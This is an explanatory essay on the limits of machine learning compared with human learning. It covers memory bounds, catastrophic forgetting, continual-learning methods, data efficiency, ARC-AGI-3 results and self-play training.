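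Some of these limits are very mild in practice. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues note that no fixed memory can hold the exact average of an endless series of coin flips, because the number of possible averages keeps growing. But a count of heads over a million flips needs only 20 bits, and each doubling of the number of flips adds one bit.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to show that the problem never goes away, however large the learner is. They treat the learner as a program that runs inside a computer as large as its world, so that it is always smaller than its surroundings. They then define a quantity called interactivity:

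interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

The complexity of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A learner has high interactivity when its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that a learner seeking interactivity can always benefit from more capacity. They also prove that, under a practical version of the measure, the learner does worse if it stops learning.

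The second result is weaker evidence than it appears. The practical version measures how much better the learner's predictions are because it keeps learning, so a learner that stops learning scores zero by definition. This doesn't show that a learner with an ordinary goal, such as curing patients or winning at chess, must also keep learning. The claim that more capacity always helps also leaves open how much it helps. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, extra parameters always reduce the error, but by less and less. Capacity is also of little use to a learner that loses the ability to change. In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, standard nonlinear networks could not sustain interactivity, whereas simpler linear networks did, and improved as they grew.

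### Memory and the human level

None of these results places the limit for machines at or below the human level. The brain is also far smaller than the world, and people continually forget and relearn. If more capacity always helps, learners whose memory can grow have the advantage, and engineers can add memory to a computer much more easily than anyone can add synapses to a brain.

The parity theorem has the same implication. A memory of 5 terabytes would fall below Raz's threshold only for puzzles with more than about 32 million switches. This figure is an ideal, because neither a neural network nor a brain can devote all its storage to one set of equations. But a computer running Gaussian elimination can come reasonably close, and can already solve parity puzzles far beyond any unaided person. The threshold grows with the square of the number of switches, so ten times the memory makes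 the largest manageable puzzle only about three times larger. There will therefore be some rules that even very large machines can't discover.

A learner with finite memory cannot know everything, and if the world is too large or changeable for its memory, it should keep updating what it knows. People do this throughout their lives, but a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training does not. For now, such a model may therefore use its limited memory less well than people do in unfamiliar work, even if it can store far more facts.

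## Can a machine keep learning after its training ends?

Developers freeze a language model's weights before release partly to keep it predictable. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the software architect Gabe Goodhart argues that people trust AI partly because its weights stay the same, so a model that worked yesterday should work today. Safety tests would go out of date if the model changed after them. Freezing the weights also prevents users from damaging the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that malicious users could easily make a model racist if it learned from all their feedback, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

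A neural network that learns something new can suddenly lose nearly all of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

### How new learning overwrites old

For example, suppose a network with only two weights rates how likely an animal is to fly. It adds one weight if the animal has wings and the other if the animal is light. Both weights start at zero.

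1. The training program shows the network a sparrow, which has wings and is light, with a correct rating of 1. Each update raises both weights equally, because both affect the rating. When each weight reaches 0.5, the rating is right.
2. The program then shows it only ostriches, which have wings but are heavy, with a correct rating of 0. The network's rating is 0.5, so the updates lower the weight for wings until it reaches 0. The weight for lightness stays at 0.5, because it doesn't affect an ostrich's rating.
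3. The network now gives the sparrow a rating of 0.5 instead of 1.

The network had enough memory for both birds. Weights of 0 for wings and 1 for lightness would rate both correctly, and training on a mixture of sparrows and ostriches would find those weights. The network forgot the sparrow because the later updates reduced only the error on ostriches. A language model has far more weights, but its skills share many of them, so training it only on new material can damage old skills in the same way.

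The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. Developers can also restrict changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or add new weights for each new skill. But replay takes storage and extra computation, protected weights are less available for new learning, and added weights make the model larger. *Low-rank adaptation*, a popular way of adding weights, trains a small extra set while leaving the original weights unchanged. According to Transformer, it works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) proves that any learner needs some minimum amount of memory to learn a series of tasks, whichever remedy it uses.

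People forget too, but usually gradually. One explanation is that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, using groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory disturbs few old ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes its connections slowly and works more like an artificial network. The brain probably uses recent memories from the hippocampus to update the neocortex over days or longer. A language model has a fast memory in its context window and a slow one in its weights, but it normally doesn't transfer what it learns in the context window to its weights.

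### Longer context and written notes

As a language model processes text, it calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token at every layer. When it reaches a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and then combines their values. The computer keeps the keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them.

This store, the key-value cache, grows with every token. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers. Each layer has eight key-value heads, which are parallel units that each store a key and a value of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

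80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that hold the model's parameters. Each user's conversation also needs its own cache, while one copy of the parameters can serve everyone.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares this with the model's parameter storage, which comes to only 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on, about 35 million times less than the cache uses per token. The model doesn't learn 35 million times as much from a token in its context, because the text itself takes up only about four bytes per token and the rest of the cache holds calculations that the model could repeat. But the cache uses so much memory per token that nobody can simply keep a career's worth of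 experience in it. Engineers can compress the cache or have the model consult only parts of it, but the model may then miss something relevant.

Models can learn well from what is in their context. Patel found that a model's suggestions for an essay improved after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Models can also perform worse in very long sessions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than people use it with.

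Written notes last longer and take up much less space. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model should finish each task by writing a few short memories, which stay in its context, and detailed documentation, which it can look up later. Coding assistants already work roughly like this. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half will fill up in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that half will last 500 days. By then the developer may have released a better model with a longer window, and the new model could take over the notes and condense them.

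The model loses anything it doesn't write down or can't put into words. In his essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) compares the method to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then giving written advice to the next. He also describes a coding assistant that undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it.

Better training could fix some of this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests rewarding a model according to how well a fresh copy performs using the model's notes, on both similar and unrelated tasks. The unrelated tasks would teach the copy when to ignore the notes. But even excellent notes might not be enough for skills that depend on practice.

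### Weights that change during use

Another approach is to give the model some weights that change while it works. Google's Titans design, published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a frozen main model. When the text contains something surprising, the system adjusts the small network so that it can recall the information later. The memory stays the same size however long the text is, so it takes up much less space than a key-value cache. But the updates take extra computation, each user needs a separate memory, and a memory of fixed size must eventually lose details.

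Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this idea by updating different parts of a network at different rates. Fast parts respond to the immediate context, while slower ones hold more stable patterns. In one of Google's experiments, models learned to translate two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone forgot much of the first language after learning the second, while one with three levels of memory retained nearly all of it.

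Transformer reports that the largest versions of HOPE, the model Google built on this design, had only 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He also objected that people still have to prepare its training data, whereas a person at work has to notice what is worth learning. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made a similar criticism of AI in general. They proposed adding a control system that would decide when to learn by watching and when by acting, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

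### Writing new facts into the main weights

The most direct approach is to keep training the model itself. This takes no extra storage and could in principle change the model's skills as well as its knowledge. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10°C. They taught Alibaba's small Qwen3 models 20 facts one after another, then asked questions without giving the facts in the prompt. Some models saw each fact only as a statement repeated in two formats, while others saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, consequences, and questions with answers.

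The models trained only on repeated statements could often reproduce a new fact but not use it. Such a model might reproduce the fact that Zorvathine melts in the cold but fail to infer that a Zorvathine container couldn't hold liquid nitrogen. After training on all 20 facts, a model with 4 billion parameters correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% when it had trained on varied examples.

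In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. How well the model remembered the first fact depended much more on how it learned the later ones than on how it had learned the first. Its accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% when the later facts were repeated statements, but 44% to 48% when they came with varied examples, however it had learned the first fact.

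Some of the forgotten facts seem to have left traces. Even when a model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in likelihood (on a logarithmic scale) that training had given to a sentence stating the fact. About 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The old information may therefore still be in the weights, with questions about it now producing newer material instead. But O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the old information.

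Continued training also harmed other abilities. Even with varied examples, the average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62%. When the researchers put the facts back into the prompt, the models answered 77% of the questions that required using those facts, compared with about 46% from the weights alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), concluded that context is more reliable for facts that must survive later training.

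The test was hard because most of the facts contradicted what the models had already learned, and the training never returned to earlier facts. Replaying them would probably have helped, and larger models might behave differently. But 20 sentences is very little to learn, and a new employee may pick up that many facts in a morning.

One popular proposal is to transfer what a model learns in its context by *self-distillation*. After a long session, the training program adjusts the model to make the same predictions without the session's text as it did with it. Patel likes this method because it needs no outside score and gives feedback on every token. O'Neill and colleagues tested a version where the teacher had the new fact in its prompt and the student did not. After 20 facts, students trained on the teacher's answers kept 13% accuracy on the earlier facts, and students trained on their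 own answers kept 27% to 31%. Both methods did worse than direct training on varied examples, which suggests that this transfer is difficult, at least for small models.

### Different changes need different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. One method that rewrote the model's prompt greatly improved its financial answers, but almost all of the gain disappeared when training moved on to biology. Only one method, a form of self-distillation that kept the model close to its earlier behaviour, finished at or above the starting score on all three tasks.

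That closeness was a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers used four copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and trained the model on facts that had changed between them. With self-distillation, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning was better at adding new facts without damaging old ones, but raised the score on changed facts by only 1.6 points on average. It also did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where a wrong judgement often earns a reward by luck.

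The most realistic test was a series of linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model a written playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step tasks from 32% to 47%. Training a smaller model's weights raised its success rate from zero to 40%, but it learned from a stronger model's successful attempts rather than its own experience. Every version rarely or never succeeded at ten-step tasks.

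Storing what a model learns in both its prompts and its weights may work better than using only one of them. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving a model's prompts and training its weights by reinforcement learning. A separate language model read the learner's attempts, including its errors, and proposed better instructions. The weights then had to store less task-specific information, and in some tests the model's behaviour drifted up to 70% less from the original's.

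The combination also helped the model keep its ability to learn. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps each on checking facts, predicting the output of computer code and answering physics questions. Its score on the code task rose from 18.5% to 21.1% with reinforcement learning alone, and to 39.8% with the combined method. In another test, a model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone could then barely learn fact-checking, while one trained by the combined method learned it about as well as the original model could.

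The prompts and the weights seem to store partly different things. On a hard fact-checking task, the model scored 11.6% with only the trained weights, 10.6% with only the improved prompts, and 21.2% with both. In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. This is some evidence that notes can't replace every kind of learning, although the model in the mathematics test was also worse at following instructions.

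Researchers have also begun to let models edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters examined and changed its own weights without ordinary training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The same month, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from so few changes suggests that the edit mainly brought out an ability the small model already had, but such edits could still become a way to correct specific weaknesses with little computation.

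### How the predictions have fared

Patel called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" in June 2025. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that a model that can't do this will not replace many employees. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and expected companies to release a flawed early version first.

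Others expected a solution sooner. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that larger systems with more context would become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Patel that the problem remained unsolved, but argued that models could transform the world anyway.

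Douglas's prediction had not come true by August 2026. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reported that month that AI agents still learned on the job through text files that software inserted, often clumsily, into their context. For example, Claude might end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. Patel had made a more cautious prediction on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in December 2025. He expected that a company would release something it called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level would take another five to ten years. The first part is hard to judge because companies can apply the name to anything from better notes to frequent retraining.

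Some products learn from use in a limited way. The programming tool Cursor learns which suggested edits people accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. It learns the same thing from everyone, and Patel wrote in June 2026 that no such system had yet learned different things for different users. But he thought that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week and then update its weights with what it learned.

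Long context and notes therefore look like the better choice for facts about a particular company, at least for now, but they probably can't fully replace practice. Frequent new models can supply some of the missing skill, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that if developers released a new one every hour, trained on the previous hour's work, this would amount to continual learning. Developers would still have to solve the forgetting problem or keep spending compute on retraining with old material.

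Copies that pool their experience could also make up for each one learning slowly, but only where many of them can practise at once. As a commenter on Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes, nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. Many ordinary jobs have a milder version of this problem. A company has only one set of colleagues, customers and unwritten rules, so a model must learn them from few examples if it is to learn them as an employee does.

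## Can machines learn from as little data as people do?

Today's language models need far more text in total than people do. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times what a person takes in.

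Some of the extra text gives the model broader knowledge than a person has, but that breadth can't explain most of the difference. A thousand people with no reading in common would together have taken in 200 billion tokens, only 1/500 of the model's total.

Patel finds similar gaps in physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving systems, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of seeing and moving. A person can also learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. The driving comparison is rougher than the one for text, because the companies want their cars to crash much less often than new teenage drivers do and may have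 collected more data than their systems needed.

Models also need a lot of data for each skill they learn after the main phase of training. According to Patel, developers employ hundreds of experts or more for each skill to write worked examples and marking guides. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

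### Evolution and the senses

The genome is too small to hold anything like a model's trained parameters, which weakens the explanation that evolution did much of the training for people. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, or one byte for each of its three billion letters. But DNA has only four different letters, so each needs only two bits, and the genome holds about 750 megabytes. A 5-terabyte model is nearly 7,000 times as large.

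Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method, including the goals that guide learning, such as what an infant pays attention to. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that these goals were the more important product of evolution. This inheritance might explain why people need less data, but it also suggests that the method is compact enough for engineers to find. And evolution can't easily explain why a model already trained on trillions of tokens still needs so many examples to learn one more skill.

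Another explanation is that people learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that sight, sound and the other senses bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, the gap with a model trained on 100 trillion tokens shrinks to a factor of 1,000. Patel doubts that most of this sensory data contributes to general intelligence, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

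Patel's reply is a stronger argument about any one sense than about all of them together, since a blind person can still hear and touch. But Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and later earned a degree and wrote books. So at least some people seem able to learn from a fairly narrow range of experience.

### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a model the size of a brain would need no more data than a person. We can use the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate the most data that extra parameters could save. In this law, the error that more parameters and data can remove is A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

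Start with a model that has the best balance of parameters and data for its compute. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so raising N by 1% and cutting D by 1% leaves it almost unchanged. This lowers the parameter term by about a% of its value and raises the data term by about b% of its value. At the best balance the two changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the parameter term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, gives the same loss as before if

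B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

which rearranges to

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which give a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. So even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original data. This factor is the same at every scale because the constants A, B and E drop out. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

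The saving is larger when a model is small relative to its training data. Developers often train such models because they cost less to run. With the same constants, a model with unlimited parameters could reach the same loss as a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, but with about 55 times less text. That would still be about 270 billion tokens, more than 1,000 times what a person takes in.

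These results extrapolate the formula far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to. Those had at most about 16 billion parameters, and a brain with 10^14 synapses is some 6,000 times larger. The exact constants make little difference: *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the saving to a factor of about 7. The bigger assumption is that the formula's two terms stay separate. If very large networks learned more from each token in a way that doesn't show up in smaller ones, the true saving could be much greater.

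Readers on the Dwarkesh website also object that loss is the wrong thing to compare. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models. A small drop in loss could also produce a large gain in some skill, including learning from a few examples. The calculation makes it unlikely that size alone will reduce the data needed for a given loss to the human level, but it does not establish how much data a larger model would need to match a person's abilities.

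### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words or at most 10 million. A child hears about 100 million words by the early teens. Part of the test uses pairs of sentences such as "the keys on the table are wet" and "the keys on the table is wet", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words.

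This suggests that a model can learn much of a language's grammar from a human amount of text, though knowledge and reasoning are harder to learn. The winners also went through the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. Presenting easy text before hard text, as parents do, mostly did not help in 2023. When the 2024 challenge offered images along with the text, no entry did better than the organisers' own models, so nobody has yet shown in this setting that richer sensory data makes up for having less text.

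In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model can do with fixed data and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, the amount Patel gives for a person. Adding parameters and passes over the data helped until the models began to memorise it and did worse on new text. The researchers fixed this by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of each model's mistakes.

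They estimate that with unlimited parameters and unlimited models to average, this method would need 5.17 times less data to match their ordinary method. They could also train a single model, one-eighth the size of the group, to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit from averaging. On mathematical text, similar techniques cut the data needed for further training by a factor of 17.5.

In 2026, the research group Q Labs ran an open competition called NanoGPT Slowrun on 100 million tokens, also with no limit on compute. Within weeks, its best entry matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. These are large gains for a few months of work, and researchers may find more. But the method may not work at the scale of a model that now needs 100 trillion tokens. Even if it did, the model would still need 10 trillion, which is 50,000 times as much text as a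 person learns from.

### Games that count every step

Machines have done much better in games, where researchers can give people and programs the same amount of practice. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a program that starts with no knowledge and plays each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. The human scores come from a professional games tester who practiced for about as long. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester 100%, EfficientZero's median score was 109%. A 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, raised this to about 129%.

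EfficientZero uses extra computation to reduce the practice it needs. It learns to predict what each move will lead to, then uses those predictions to try out moves before making one in the game. It also trains repeatedly on its stored experience.

These results don't mean that EfficientZero learned every game faster. People usually become competent at a new game within minutes because they already know what ladders, keys and enemies are. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that disguising such objects increased the time people took to finish a simple game from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Much of human data efficiency thus comes from applying what people had already learned.

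The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a newer test meant to limit that advantage. It consists of 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. The test counts every move but not the time spent thinking between moves.

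For each level, the scoring program divides a typical person's number of moves by the machine's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 moves and a machine needs 100, the machine gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. To find the typical number of moves, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* tested 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. The number used for each level is the median among those who finished that level.

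ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. Some may have run out of time, since participants tried about nine games in 90 minutes. Even so, a machine that scores 100% does better than most of the people tested.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

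That score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. The table compares later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

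| Model | Score in ARC Prize's main table | Score in the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the earlier model had used the standard harness. With the same harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, though, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it down.

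Models may also have practised on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, because a Google model used the tests' number code for colours although it wasn't in the prompt. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The games behind the official scores are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes memorising answers unlikely but doesn't rule out training on similar games. People also had an advantage, since many of them had presumably played other video games.

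The low number of moves required expensive computation. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 per game, while the human players received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Leading models tend either to work out the rules and play efficiently or to fail, whereas ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more moves than people even in games they could finish. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for a purpose-built agent, which cleared 143 of 183 public levels and used a median of 0.77 times as many moves as humans on those it cleared.

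Results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that a machine can learn some unfamiliar things from less experience than people need. But unlike driving and most office jobs, its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and always respond to the same moves in the same way. The ability is also far from universal, since several smaller models released in October and November 2026 scored below 6% on it.

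### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

GPT-6 Astra's weights did not change while it played. It learned each game in its context, where it kept track of objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. Patel's comparison is mainly about the data needed to set the weights, so it can be correct even though models now do well on ARC-AGI-3.

Training the weights is slow because each example changes them only slightly, and larger changes would damage other skills. But it can produce a model that learns quickly from its context. If an article introduces an unfamiliar name in its first line and uses it again later, a model that can learn the name from one mention will predict the rest of the article better, so training strengthens that ability. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain general procedures for using new information.

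In Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024), researchers put a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the model's context. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This fits with the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, in which small models used new facts much better when the facts were in the prompt than when they were in the models' weights.

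A fair comparison therefore has to specify what counts as data. Someone who wants to build a capable learner from nothing should count all of it, and by that measure people need far less. For a new task given to an existing model, counting only the new examples makes more sense, just as an employer doesn't count a new employee's childhood as job training. Counted this way, the best models can match or beat people when the material fits in the context window. They still do badly when a skill has to last or takes months of practice.

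### When the gap may not matter

Patel himself argues that inefficient training can be worth its cost. It would never be worth training a person who had to study every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions. If training and data cost $10 billion and the model handled 100 billion sessions, that would be 10 cents per session. A method that needed a thousand times less data might save each customer only a few cents.

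One reader on the Dwarkesh website concludes that developers should build on what machines already do well and stop worrying about human learning. Patel agrees that it makes sense to keep scaling current methods, but he thinks the gap in data efficiency shows what machines still lack. He thinks a model that combined human data efficiency with a digital learner's speed and ability to be copied would be far more powerful than today's models.

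Spreading the cost works best for tasks that many customers share. It works less well for jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and Patel counts software engineering among these jobs. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

For some skills, experts are scarcer than money. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training tasks for AI developers, says his work depends on specialists who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and that good ones are in limited supply. Tom Davidson expects researchers to solve sample efficiency fairly quickly, since people show that learning from little data is possible. Tom Reed, who wrote *The Goodhart Singularity*, told Transformer that even very good automated researchers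 would probably be worse at the kind of research needed to find a new way of learning.

Spreading the cost also doesn't help with tasks that have very few examples. If only 40 people have ever had a disease, a model that needs thousands of cases cannot learn to treat it, while a doctor may learn something useful from the first few.

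## Can computing power replace human-made data?

When human examples are scarce, a learner can sometimes use computation to make its own. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games, and still became far stronger than any human player. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program repeatedly searched for better moves than it would otherwise have played, then learned to play those moves without searching.

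### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

The program used a neural network that looked at a position and produced two outputs, a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who would win. The network's weights started out random, so its first moves were random too. Training then repeated the following steps:

1. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed one line of play, favouring moves that the network thought likely, that had done well in earlier simulations or that the program had rarely tried. When the simulation reached a new position, the network predicted the winner, and the program used this to update its opinion of the moves that led there.
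2. The program chose its move according to how many simulations had tried each one. These choices were usually much stronger than the network's first guesses.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner.
4. The training program adjusted the network to make its guesses more like the results of the search, and its predictions more like the actual results. The next search then started from a better network.

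Apart from a small penalty on large weights, step 4 reduces this error:

error = (z − v)² − the sum, over all moves, of π × log p

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the probability the search assigned to it and p is the probability the network assigned to it.

Researchers call step 4 distillation because the network learns to produce immediately what the search took 1,600 simulations to find. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the 4.9 million training games required around 1.6 trillion simulations. This computation replaced the human games that earlier versions had learned from.

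A larger version of the program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, its network reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015, so the network had learned much of what its searches found.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

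The same method worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. It used 5,000 chips to generate games in that time, which would have taken one chip more than two years. Each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so skill at Go did not carry over to chess.

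### Language models and automatic checkers

Developers train language models in a similar way when a program can check the answers. Transformer describes a simple version in which a model produces many mathematics problems and solutions, and later models train only on those that pass a check.

In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. If 2 of 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.125, so each right solution is 0.875 above it and each wrong one is 0.125 below. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model has no difference to learn from. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the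 time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a model already trained on ordinary text and gave it no human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps, which is a kind of search. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had already learned a lot of mathematics from people, so computation replaced only the additional examples that developers would otherwise have paid experts to write.

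### Can processing add information?

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to rule out learning anything new this way. Suppose W is something we want to know about, X is the data we have about it, and Y is anything we calculate from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, for example, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the photograph. If a model's synthetic data is only a processed form of its training data, it would seem to be worthless.

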